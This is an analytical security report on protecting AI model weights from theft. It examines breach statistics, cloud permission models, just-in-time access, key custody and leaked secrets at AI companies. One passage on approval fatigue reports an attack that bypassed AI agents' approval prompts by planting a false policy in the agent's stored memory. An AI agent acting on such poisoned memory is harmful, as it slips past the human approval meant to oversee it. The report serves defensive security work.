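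A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against theft if most thefts become public. If four in five did, the chance that three separate thefts had all stayed secret would be under 1 per cent, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had not been three. If only one in five did, the chance would be about 51 per cent, and the lack of reports would be weak evidence. Nobody knows the figure for model weights, but RAND's interviews suggest it is low for operations by leading states.

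## Breach surveys and incident databases

Surveys and incident databases cover hundreds or thousands of breaches, so they can show what share began in each way, which case reports cannot. Nearly all include only organisations that suffered a breach, so they provide limited evidence about prevention.

### Verizon's database

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon converts the records to a common vocabulary and drops most of those with too little detail. It defines an incident as any event that harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000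 breaches.

Verizon records how intruders first got in, excluding breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access. Of the remaining breaches, 31 per cent began with a software flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Phishing accounted for 16 per cent and credential abuse, such as signing in with a stolen password, for 13 per cent. Another 6 per cent began with pretexting, in which the attacker uses an invented story to persuade the victim to help.

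Credential abuse led the previous year with 22 per cent, but part of its fall comes from a change in method. Verizon added pretexting to the list this year, and some cases moved there. Under the old method, credential abuse would be at 16 per cent.

These figures also describe only how intruders first got in. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other method on its list. The Storm-0501 intrusions that began at an unpatched server would count as entry through a software flaw, although the group reached the cloud with stolen credentials. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), 83 per cent of the cases in which intruders gained higher privileges involved no software flaw. At the engineering firm, prompt patching would keep some intruders out of the office network but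 would do little to stop one already inside from reaching the weights.

Patching is slow. Verizon examined scans of more than 13,000 organisations for vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited. The median organisation took 43 days to fix such a vulnerability completely, longer than the month RAND allows at its lowest security level. In separate records from one scanning company, 60 to 70 per cent of these vulnerabilities were still open after a week, which is RAND's deadline for critical fixes at SL3.

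#### What counts as a third party

Third parties played a part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent. Verizon uses the term for three situations:

- An intruder exploits a flaw or back door in a supplier's product.
- An intruder takes the organisation's data from a supplier that holds it, as happened to customers of Fireworks AI.
- An intruder uses a supplier's connection or credentials to get into the organisation, as in the ConnectWise attack.

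The first situation is very broad. It includes a breach that happens because a company forgot to update its own email server, if another company wrote the software. Verizon puts most of its roughly 6,200 software-flaw cases in this group. It counts about 10,700 third-party breaches in total, so flaws in suppliers' products probably account for between 29 and 58 per cent of them. The third-party total therefore does not mean that nearly half of all breaches began with a break-in at a supplier.

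The shares also vary by industry. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 38 per cent of breaches at manufacturers and 22 per cent at financial firms began with a software flaw. Espionage was a motive in 15 per cent of breaches at manufacturers and 3 per cent at financial firms. The engineering firm's drawings and inspection reports probably make it more like a manufacturer than a bank.

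#### What the database misses

Verizon's breach report counts a breach only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a contributor recorded enough about it. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, warns against treating its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of the recorded breaches, but that doesn't mean an organisation has a 48 per cent chance of a ransomware attack.

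Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points. This covers only random sampling error, not bias in which breaches reach its contributors. Verizon now collects data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups, and it acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented as a result. Quiet thefts of weights are probably underrepresented, as they are in case reports.

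The known leaks of model weights differ from breaches in general. Insiders were involved in 12 per cent of the breaches Verizon recorded, and many of those cases were mistakes, whereas authorised recipients probably leaked the LLaMA and Miqu weights.

Staff can also leak a proprietary dataset without any intruder. Verizon studied 858,440 events in which monitoring software detected employees sending company data to AI services their employer had not approved. Source code was the most common type of data sent. Research or technical documents were involved in 3.2 per cent of the violations, or about 27,000 events if that share applies to the whole set. These events breached company policy, but Verizon doesn't treat them as confirmed data breaches.

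### Two answers from Google

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. It gives two separate counts of how intruders got in, one for incidents on Google's own cloud platform and one for cases that Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, handled in cloud systems and online business software from any provider.

| Route in | Incidents on Google Cloud | Mandiant's cases, all providers |
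|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 2% |
| Weak or missing credentials (Google Cloud); identity problems of all kinds (Mandiant) | 27.2% | 83% |
| Misconfiguration | 21.0% | 7% |
| Exposed interfaces | 4.9% | No separate figure |
| Other | 2.5% | 8% |

Software flaws rank first in one column and last in the other, partly because the categories are defined differently. Mandiant's 83 per cent includes phishing, stolen credentials, malicious insiders and the abuse of suppliers' access, some of which Verizon would class as third-party. Phishing and stolen credentials make up 52 per cent.

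The victims probably differ too. Some of the attackers on Google Cloud were looking for any vulnerable machine to mine cryptocurrency on, and automated scans for unpatched software find plenty. Companies usually call in Mandiant for more serious incidents. Intruders went after data in 73 per cent of its cases, and in 45 per cent they stole data without immediately attempting extortion. One group linked to Iran stayed in a victim's systems for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data, about seven times the size of the engineering firm's weight file. Mandiant's column is the better guide for an organisation worried about theft of datasets or weights.

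The Google Cloud column also appears to rest on few incidents. The smallest sample that could produce all of its percentages is 81 incidents, of which 36 would involve software flaws and 22 would involve credentials. If the two routes were equally common, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

Google reports that software flaws rose from 2.9 per cent of incidents in the first half of 2025, a share that could represent one incident out of 34. It also gives 2.9 per cent as the earlier figure for remote code execution flaws alone, so it may have classified incidents differently in the two half-years. Google attributes the rise to stronger default settings closing easier routes for attackers, which may be right but also reflects well on its product.

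### IBM's survey and the cost of each location

IBM sponsors a yearly survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). According to the magazine CFO, Ponemon interviewed 3,558 people at these organisations, or about six at each. The survey estimates the cost of each breach from the accounts of people who dealt with it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 4.99 million dollars.

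Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the averages by where the data was stored. (Its headline puts the overall average at 6 million dollars, which is actually IBM's figure for breaches in which attackers used AI.)

| Where the data was | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| On-premises | $4.56 million |
| Public cloud | $5.38 million |
| A mix of on-premises, private cloud and public cloud | $5.39 million |

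Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that 30 per cent of the breaches involved data stored on-premises, more than in private cloud, public cloud or hybrid environments. The two findings do not show that an organisation's own servers are the most dangerous place for data or the cheapest place to lose it.

The 30 per cent depends on how much data organisations keep on-premises, which cannot be determined from the survey's sample. Suppose 500 companies keep their data on their own servers and 250 keep it in a public cloud, and that in one year 30 of the first group and 25 of the second suffer a breach. More companies in the on-premises group are breached, but its breach rate is 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the cloud group. With different group sizes, the on-premises rate could be higher.

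The same problem affects the trend. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that the on-premises share was 20 per cent two years earlier and interprets the rise as a sign that older systems remain vulnerable. The rise could equally mean that more organisations now keep data on their own machines, perhaps because of rules on where data may be held. IBM argues that on-premises storage leaves patching, physical security and access management entirely to the organisation's own staff. That is true, but it doesn't depend on the survey, and IBM sells hybrid cloud services.

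The cost figures for each storage location come from different groups of victims. IBM's average for a breach in the United States is 11.5 million dollars. If breaches elsewhere cost 4.5 million on average, a group with 12 percentage points fewer American companies would have an average about 0.84 million lower, enough to account for the whole gap between on-premises and public cloud. The survey may well have a more even mix than this. Large companies are also more likely to spread their data over several locations, and their breaches may cost more wherever the data is stored.

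Even a fair comparison of breach costs would not show which location is safer, because that also depends on how often breaches happen. In IBM's figures, a public cloud breach costs 1.18 times as much as an on-premises one, so on-premises storage would have lower expected losses only if its yearly chance of a breach were less than 1.18 times the cloud's. The survey covers only organisations that had breaches, so it can't be used to estimate either probability.

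Breaches of mixed environments took the longest to find and contain, at 256 days compared with an average of 247, according to Baker Donelson. That fits the case reports, in which investigators had to piece together records from several systems. But the nine-day difference is small, and the victims may again differ in size.

These costs have little to do with model weights. The breaches in the survey exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records each, and a stolen weight file contains no customer records. Attackers took intellectual property, a category that could include weights, drawings or source code, in 32 per cent of the breaches.

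### The 92 per cent

According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), more than one in five surveyed organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. The usual causes were in the surrounding systems, such as compromised interfaces and plug-ins (27 per cent) and cloud misconfigurations (27 per cent). Of the organisations that reported an attack, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI.

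Only 40 per cent of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60 per cent of those with an AI incident would have lacked them even if controls made no difference. The 92 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that missing controls let the attackers in than it seems on its own.

A rough table shows how far the figures differ from that. It is based on the assumption that the 40 per cent applies to all 602 organisations, and on Baker Donelson's figure of 21 per cent for the share with an AI incident.

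| | AI incident | No AI incident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked AI access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| All | 126 | 476 | 602 |

If controls made no difference, about 76 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident would have lacked them. The actual number is 116, about 40 more than expected.

An odds ratio measures the strength of the link between lacking controls and having an AI incident. From the published percentages, the odds of lacking controls were 92 to 8, or 11.5, among organisations with an AI incident and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the whole sample. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 7.7. This understates the link because the whole sample includes the organisations with AI incidents. Comparing those 126 organisations with the other 476 gives an odds ratio of about 11.

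The 7.7 is still useful as the ratio between the two groups' rates of AI incidents, which were 32 per cent for organisations without controls and 4 per cent for those with them. On its face, this is a larger difference than most security measures could be expected to make.

One good reason to doubt it is that the table includes only organisations that suffered a breach, which can create a link where none exists. Suppose that 1 per cent of all organisations have an AI incident each year, with or without controls, but that those with controls are larger and have ordinary breaches twice as often, say 10 per cent a year against 5 per cent. A survey of breached organisations would then find AI incidents in 9 per cent of those with controls and 17 per cent of those without. The controls would appear to cut the risk nearly in half even though they had no effect. Selection of this kind would have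 to be far stronger to produce a ratio of 7.7 by itself.

The answers are also self-reported. An organisation whose AI was attacked has looked for what went wrong and is likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper", while one with no such incident has had less reason to check. The two percentages may come from different questions. IBM describes the 92 per cent as lacking *proper* access controls and the 40 per cent as *using* them, while Cybersecurity Dive describes the 40 per cent as limiting access to AI systems. If only 20 per cent of the organisations without an AI incident would have called their controls proper, the odds ratio would fall from 11 to about 2.9.

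The odds ratio also depends on a small count, since only ten organisations had both controls and an AI incident. If five more of the 126 had described their controls as adequate, the ratio would drop to about 6.7. Including companies that hardly use AI could have the opposite effect and make controls look less useful than they are, because these companies have no reason to install AI controls and little chance of an AI incident.

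The survey seems consistent with access controls helping, but it can't show how much they help. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) goes further and states that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". Supporting that claim would require a comparison with organisations that had no breach. Insurers can make that comparison because they keep records on customers who never file a claim.

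Readers could make the same mistake with the survey's figures on encryption. Of the organisations surveyed, 37 per cent said they encrypt sensitive data both on disk and in transit. Without the figure for organisations that avoided a breach, nobody can tell whether 37 per cent is unusually low.

### The October 2026 rise

By the end of November 2026, Verizon's newest data was 13 months old, Google's 11 months and IBM's nine. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predates the surge in finding software flaws with AI, so the surge cannot explain why flaws already ranked first in that data.

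The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. Most reported sharp increases, which many put at between 30 and 100 per cent, compared with either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. The attacks on AI platforms that autumn were part of the rise.

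| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Tripled |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%; severe cases level |
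| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | No change |

The firms counted different things over different periods, so their figures can't sensibly be averaged. Some of the growth in requests may come from the same victims calling several firms. Sygnia turned away as many companies on 29 October as it had between January and June, and each of them presumably called another firm. News of the attacks would have prompted other companies to ask for help with events they might once have ignored. A firm that gained customers during the year would also see more incidents even if each customer had the same number as before.

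Sophos and Huntress are important exceptions because they saw no change, which suggests that the rise did not reach every kind of customer. However, Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours, so its cases may have become harder. Rapid7's figures suggest that growth was mainly in minor intrusions. Even so, repeated calls and nervous customers are unlikely to explain all of a rise that occurred at most of the 16 firms, in several countries.

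Reuters asked how many incidents there were, not how they began, so its survey cannot update Verizon's percentages, but it does show how easily they could have changed. In Verizon's data, 31 of every 100 breaches began with software flaws and 13 with credential abuse. If 60 more breaches were added to those 100 and all began with stolen credentials, credential abuse would rise to 46 per cent and software flaws would fall to 19 per cent. If all 60 began with software flaws, those would account for 57 per cent. The autumn attackers' interest in keys makes some shift towards credentials plausible, but AI-assisted discovery of flaws makes a shift towards software flaws plausible too.

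Verizon's reporting year runs from November to October, so its next edition will cover the period through October 2026. If Verizon keeps to its usual timetable, that edition will appear in spring 2027.

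## Access privileges: how they are managed and what scans of live systems find

What an intruder can reach with a stolen credential depends on its permissions. At the engineering firm, one engineer's account might open every checkpoint or only a folder of test files.

### How a cloud decides on a request

Cloud providers hold permissions in policies, which are lists of statements. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, divide an AWS statement into four parts: the principal (the person or software asking), the action, the resource, and the effect (allow or deny). An identity policy belongs to a person or machine identity and lists what that identity may do. A resource policy belongs to a bucket or a key and lists who may use it. Organisation-wide limits cap what these policies can allow across all of a company's accounts, but grant no permissions themselves.

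Suppose an engineer asks for the final checkpoint. AWS in effect does the following:

1. It checks the credentials to establish who is asking.
2. It looks for a statement that denies the request. One matching denial in any policy is enough to refuse it.
3. It checks that the organisation-wide limits permit the action.
4. It looks for a statement that allows the request, in the engineer's identity policy or in the bucket's resource policy. One is enough if the engineer and the bucket belong to the same AWS account. Otherwise both policies must allow it.
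5. If the firm uses its own master key, the key service makes a similar check on the right to decrypt.

AWS refuses a request if no policy statement allows it. In Azure and Google Cloud, a role granted near the top of a company's resource hierarchy applies to everything below it.

Either policy can grant access, so a reviewer who reads only the engineers' policies will miss a bucket whose own policy admits someone else. Removing a permission from one policy may also change nothing if another policy still grants it, so an explicit denial is more dependable.

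Statements can carry conditions, such as the network a request must come from. A data perimeter uses conditions to make valid credentials work only from the organisation's own accounts and networks. The intruder who stole the training server's credentials could not then use them from a laptop at home, and would have to work through the firm's own machines, where egress limits and monitoring apply.

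In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers, 55 per cent of organisations on AWS had a data perimeter, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Most set it on individual buckets. An organisation-wide limit on identities was used by 2.3 per cent, and one on resources by 0.4 per cent. Datadog counts an organisation if any of its policies contains a relevant condition, so a company that protects one bucket in 500 counts the same as one that protects them all.

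The protection that organisation-wide limits give also depends on who can edit them. Wiz investigated an intrusion on Google Cloud by an attacker with stolen service account keys. The attacker added a foreign domain to the company's list of permitted domains, gave an outside account editing rights on a project, then reversed both changes within 30 minutes. On AWS, the limits on identities do not apply to the management account, which controls all of a company's other accounts. Datadog found that 14 per cent of organisations run virtual machines in the management account, up from 9 per cent in 2025. An intruder who takes over one of those machines may be able to reach the whole organisation.

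### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Writing a separate policy for every person soon becomes unmanageable, so most companies use role-based access. The engineering firm would define a role such as "release engineer", attach permissions to it and assign people to it. People tend to accumulate roles over time. Someone who moves from training models to supporting clients may keep the old role for years because nobody has a reason to remove it.

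Attribute-based access control grants access by comparing labels instead. The firm could label each bucket of reports with a client's name, label each engineer's account with the clients that engineer serves, and write one rule that lets engineers read a bucket when its label matches one of theirs. A new client needs new labels but no new role. This would give the firm the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. The labels become sensitive, because anyone who can edit them can grant access without changing a policy.

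Under least privilege, each identity has only the permissions its task needs. Developers often grant permissions with wildcards instead. A wildcard is a pattern that matches many actions or resources at once, so the developer does not have to work out which of a storage service's many actions a program uses. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, a wildcard exposed more than 700 storage buckets in the breach at the bank Capital One.

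Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications built on AWS's service for running small programs on demand. Their tool reads an application's code, works out which permissions its calls to cloud services need, and compares these with the permissions the developer granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The tool found unneeded permissions in 47.7 per cent of applications.

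One task-management application had five functions that shared a single policy with six permissions, though each function needed only one. The function that listed tasks could also delete them, so an intruder who took over that function could have wiped the records. Twelve applications had permissions they didn't need to switch off logging or delete alarms.

The study found that developers could remove 99.65 per cent of the permissions they had granted, mostly from the 184 applications that used wildcards for actions. Those applications held about 98 per cent of all the permissions. In the other 605, developers could still remove 62 per cent. Wildcards for resources matter more for the engineering firm. About 45 per cent of the applications applied a permission to every resource in the account. If the firm's transfer job had read access of this kind, its credentials would open the checkpoints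 as well as the cleaned reports.

Trimmed permissions are useful only if the software still works. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran functions from their case-study applications with the original and the reduced permissions. On real AWS, nine of the 31 functions could not run for unrelated reasons. Of the other 22, 21 behaved the same after trimming, although six of those had already been failing. In each of the two environments they tested, one function failed after trimming. They attribute only one of these failures to missing permissions, in a case where the tool had overlooked a call made through third-party software.

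Because of such oversights, the tool probably overstates the excess somewhat. The sample is also public code from GitHub, including demonstrations that no company depends on, so a company's private systems could be better or worse.

Even a narrow policy can become broader without its owner's involvement, because cloud providers update the ready-made policies they offer. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support service, which was meant to have access only to information about the files.

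On-premises directories have the same problem. Microsoft's incident responders often find several service accounts with domain administrator rights, which give control of every machine in the domain. Granting those rights is an easy way to make a script work. At the engineering firm, a forgotten script with such rights could give an attacker access to the synchronisation server and, from there, the cloud.

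### Every identity that can reach the weight file

Intruders commonly collect credentials in stages. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek summary of Microsoft's annual report on digital defence, describes a recurring sequence in which the intruder takes over a person's account, finds the keys of machine identities and uses them to gain higher privileges. In 52.2 per cent of the intrusions that began with a valid account, the intruder went on to steal more credentials.

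A list of people allowed to read the weight file therefore leaves out most of the ways to access it. The table assumes that 20 engineers at the firm have permanent read access.

| Identity | Route to the weights | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty engineers | Read the checkpoints and the registry directly | Just-in-time access |
| Training job and evaluation scripts | Read the checkpoint bucket directly | Least privilege, with no right to read the released model |
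| Deployment software and four cloud serving hosts | Read the registry directly | Least privilege and short-lived tokens |
| Backup software | Reads the file to copy it | Encrypting the file first, with a key the backup system lacks |
| Storage administrators | Add themselves to the bucket's policy | Separate custody of keys; two-person approval |
| Key administrators | Give themselves the right to decrypt | No storage rights for these accounts |
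| Host administrators | Log in to a training or serving machine and use its identity, or read its memory | Just-in-time access |
| Build pipeline, and anyone who can change its code | Install code that copies the weights from a serving host | Two-person approval of code; federation in place of stored keys |
| Backup administrators | Restore a copy to a place they control | Separate custody of keys |
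| Directory administrators and the synchronisation server | Reset an engineer's password or add an account to a group | Separate cloud-only accounts with hardware keys |
| Administrators of the cloud organisation | Remove limits or take over other accounts | Two-person approval |
| The utility's administrators | Read the file on their own two machines | None of the firm's access controls |

The cloud provider's operators could be added, since they control the physical machines. None of the controls in the table applies to them either.

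#### Just-in-time access

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that its red teams mostly exploit "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time. Under just-in-time access, the firm's engineers would have no read permission by default. An engineer who needed a checkpoint would request access, give a reason and sign in again with a hardware key. The system would check the request against its rules, perhaps refer it to a colleague, and grant a role that expires after two hours. It would also log the request, so an investigator could compare each download with a stated reason.

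This blocks direct access by an intruder who has an engineer's credentials but cannot pass the new check. It does little to protect the access held by the training job and the serving hosts, which start at any hour without a person present to justify that access to a reviewer. The firm could still disable the training job's identity between runs.

#### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires a second person to confirm a sensitive action before the system carries it out. At the firm, sensitive actions would include changes to the bucket's policy, new versions of the serving software and full copies of the weights. The approval rule must also cover changes to itself, or a single administrator could remove it and proceed alone.

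The two accounts also need to be independent. If both belong to the office directory, an intruder who controls the directory could reset both passwords and approve their own request. Hardware keys that only the cloud service can replace would prevent this.

#### Separate custody of keys

A firm can put one team in charge of storage and another in charge of the master key, so that neither can read the weights alone. This split also keeps a backup administrator from reading an encrypted copy they restore elsewhere.

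Some providers let customers keep the master key outside the cloud, for instance on hardware in their own building. The customer could then block all further decryption even if an intruder had taken over its cloud organisation. However, a serving host could not load the model while the connection to that building was down. Keeping the key outside the cloud also does not stop an intruder who takes over the training job or a serving host.

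#### Short-lived tokens in place of stored keys

Workload identity federation lets software authenticate without a stored key. If the firm builds its serving software on GitHub, for example, GitHub issues each build a signed token that names the repository and branch. The build presents the token to the cloud, which checks the signature and compares the names with a rule set by the firm. If they match, the cloud returns credentials that typically expire within an hour. A rule that accepts any repository in the company would let a neglected test project obtain the same credentials.

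The transfer job on the firm's own servers can use a token or certificate that the firm issues itself. This removes the key from the script, but whoever controls the issuing server can then obtain cloud credentials, so the firm has to protect that server as carefully as the directory.

Short credential lifetimes protect against attackers who find or use a credential late. Wiz saw other groups use credentials stolen in supply-chain attacks long after the theft, and those credentials would have been useless if they had expired after an hour.

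A thief who is already inside could copy the firm's weight file 32 times in an hour at 10 Gbit/s. Attackers have adapted too. A version of the malware that spread through software packages in the spring of 2026 took federation tokens from the memory of build machines, and Datadog notes that related malware collects the short-lived credentials that cloud servers receive. Monitoring can catch some of this. In one of Wiz's cases, credentials issued to a Linux server appeared in the logs with the signature of a Windows machine.

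Datadog examined how organisations that build software with GitHub's automation service sign in to each cloud.

| Cloud | Only short-lived tokens | Both methods | Only stored keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

In security terms, organisations that use both methods are closer to those with only stored keys, since an intruder who finds a stored key can still use it. Counted this way, 95 per cent of the organisations on Azure still have keys that an intruder could use.

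### Counting identity-hours

One way to measure standing access is to multiply the number of identities that can read a file by the hours each can read it. A week has 168 hours, so 20 engineers with permanent access add up to 3,360 identity-hours. If the firm switches to just-in-time access and grants five two-hour sessions in a week, the total falls to 10, a reduction of 99.7 per cent.

Cutting the hours of access by 99.7 per cent, or 336-fold, does not make theft 336 times less likely. Suppose an intruder controls an engineer's laptop for a week. Under permanent access, the intruder can copy the file at once. Under just-in-time access, the intruder can wait for the engineer to open a session and copy the file in less than two minutes. If the system approves routine requests automatically, the intruder can also request a session in the engineer's name. This intruder's chance of success therefore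 hardly changes. If a colleague reviews the requests and rejects nine in ten false ones, the chance falls, but mainly because of the review rather than the shorter hours.

The total also leaves out eight machine identities: the training job, the evaluation scripts, the deployment software, the backup software and the four cloud serving hosts. Together they add 1,344 identity-hours a week. With these included, just-in-time access reduces the total from 4,704 to 1,354, or by 71 per cent. Nearly all the remaining hours belong to the machine identities, which just-in-time access does not cover.

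Identity-hours show a firm where its standing access is and indicate how much an intruder with one stolen password could reach at a random moment. Estimating the chance of a breach would require data on which organisations suffered one.

### Emergency accounts, approval fatigue and delays

A company that removes all standing access can lock itself out, because if the approval system or the identity provider fails, nobody can grant a session to repair it. Companies therefore keep emergency accounts, the "break glass" accounts that worried RAND's experts. Two of them add 336 identity-hours a week, compared with the engineers' 10. But an account whose hardware key is kept in a safe is much harder to steal than one used daily, which is another reason not to treat identity-hours as a measure of risk. Like other top administrator accounts, emergency accounts should exist only in the cloud, and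 every sign-in should trigger an alarm. Somebody also has to test them, because a broken one will probably go unnoticed until it is needed.

Reviewers who approve too many requests stop reading them. If each of the 20 engineers made three requests every working day, the firm's reviewers would see 300 a week. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, reviewers would see one about every 33 weeks, after approving thousands of honest ones. Microsoft (2026) reports that approval prompts also failed in its tests of AI agents. In some tests people ignored the prompts, and in others an attacker bypassed them by planting a false policy in the agent's stored memory. The firm could let its system decide routine requests by rule and send reviewers only the few that matter, such as a request for a full copy of the weights. With five requests a week, for example, reviewers would have time to question the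 engineer.

Approval delays also waste working time. If 20 engineers each wait 15 minutes for approval twice a day, the firm loses ten working hours a day, more than one person's full-time job. Frustrated staff also find ways round controls, such as keeping a local copy that may be less secure than the original.

Narrow access rules are hardest on people who explore data. An engineer trying to explain why the model misreads corrosion reports cannot say in advance which of thousands of files will help, so requiring a reason for each file would stop the work. The firm could give such engineers a role that covers the relevant clients and expires when the project ends, in a workspace that lets them read and analyse reports but limits downloads. Someone who misused that role could still see a great deal. Restricting access to the weights disrupts less work because few people need to open them.

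### Old keys and excess permissions

Security companies can measure standing access on a large scale because their software reads customers' cloud settings. These settings record each key's creation date and each policy's text, so the counts themselves are usually accurate.

The table gives the ages of long-lived keys, which work until someone cancels them. The first column comes from Datadog (2025) and the others from its 2026 study. The 2026 study gives the share of keys created within the past year, and the table shows the remaining share.

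| Type of account | Key over a year old, 2025 | Key over a year old, 2026 | Key over three years old, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 55% | 59% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra applications | 40% | 34% | 13% |

In 2023, 20 per cent of keys on AWS and about 17 per cent on Google Cloud were over three years old, and both shares have risen since. This could reflect growing neglect, but the shares can also rise as companies become safer, because they cover only accounts that have an active key. If a company has 100 keys, 20 of them over three years old, and replaces 40 of the newer ones with single sign-on or short-lived tokens, the share of old keys rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Some companies may be replacing keys in this way, since the share of organisations that use only single sign-on for people who sign in to AWS's console rose from 55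 per cent in 2024 to 63 per cent in 2026.

AI services have introduced new long-lived keys. Datadog found them in nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini and 17 per cent of those using Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers. Azure's AI service creates such keys by default, and 97 per cent of organisations keep that setting. Thieves targeted these keys in the autumn of 2026.

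Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of non-human identities hold critical excessive permissions, compared with 37 per cent of human ones. It also reports that 18 per cent of organisations have overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can take on, and that 73 per cent of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models, are inactive. At the engineering firm, an inactive SageMaker role might still have read access to the checkpoint bucket months after the last training run.

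Tenable does not state in its summary how many organisations it scanned or how it defines a critical excess. A looser definition would raise the 52 per cent figure, and a longer list of risky permissions could too. An inactive role may also still be needed. The firm's role for restoring backups, for example, may go unused for a year and then be essential after a flood.

Inactive identities take little effort to remove. Microsoft deleted 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants from its own systems, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Microsoft sells identity software and still had this many, so ordinary firms will probably find some too.

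Scans seldom show whether anyone has exploited the weaknesses they count. A four-year-old key may have been stolen or may never have left the server. Incident reports occasionally provide this evidence. Wiz tracks an extortion group that prefers service accounts and roles to people's accounts. At one cloud-hosted AI development platform, the group started from a single service account and extracted thousands of secrets across several projects, including customers' credentials. This case confirms that excess permissions can do serious harm, but it does not indicate how many of Tenable's 52 per cent will ever lead to harm.

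These companies also sell products that address the problems they report. Tenable's summary ends by recommending its own just-in-time product, and Datadog and Wiz sell cloud security software. This gives each company a reason to choose definitions that produce large numbers, though it is no reason to think the counts are false. Their customers may not be typical either. Companies that pay for such monitoring probably take more care than average, so the figures for everyone else would probably be worse. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who had no product to sell, also found widespread excess privileges in a different kind of system, so the general finding is credible even if no single percentage is.

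### Leaked secrets at AI companies

In November 2025 Wiz searched for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65 per cent had leaked at least one verified secret on GitHub. This figure excludes the few companies not on GitHub, so it represents roughly 30 companies.

The researchers searched more widely than most scanners do, covering the full history of each repository, deleted copies, logs from automated builds, and short snippets of code that people share. They also searched the personal repositories of employees, whom they identified from followers, contributors and accounts with the company's name in them. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret, while another with 60 public repositories had not.

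Besides the token for about a thousand private models, Wiz found keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. These keys exposed the training data of many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach anyone or received no reply. A leaked key can then stay usable for a long time, as xAI's did.

The 65 per cent figure is the share of companies with at least one leak, so it depends on company size. If each of a company's 100 staff had an independent 1 per cent chance of having leaked a working secret at some time, the company would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. The figure is therefore compatible with almost all staff being careful, which makes training a weak remedy on its own. Short-lived tokens would help more, because a token left in an old file would already have expired.

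Wiz sells secret scanning and chose companies it expected to have leaks. But it counted only secrets it had verified, which helps keep keys that no longer work from inflating the figure. It did not report whether attackers had found any of the secrets first.

### Decoys

Decoy servers such as Wiz's honeypots catch attacks that a scan of settings cannot detect. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to one, so nearly every connection is at least suspicious. Interest in decoys for AI software has grown because so many companies now run that software themselves. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of organisations use managed AI services, while 90 per cent of cloud environments have self-hosted AI software and 63 per cent have self-hosted models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026), Wiz took the data from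 anonymised settings in hundreds of thousands of environments and treats the figures as lower bounds. Many of the self-hosted models are probably public, so nobody needs to steal them.

In 90 days of data from its decoys, Wiz found attackers looking for keys to AI providers and for LiteLLM's master key. Some read the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. They also asked the decoy which model it ran, probably to decide whether its access was worth using. Others installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz does not count the attacks.

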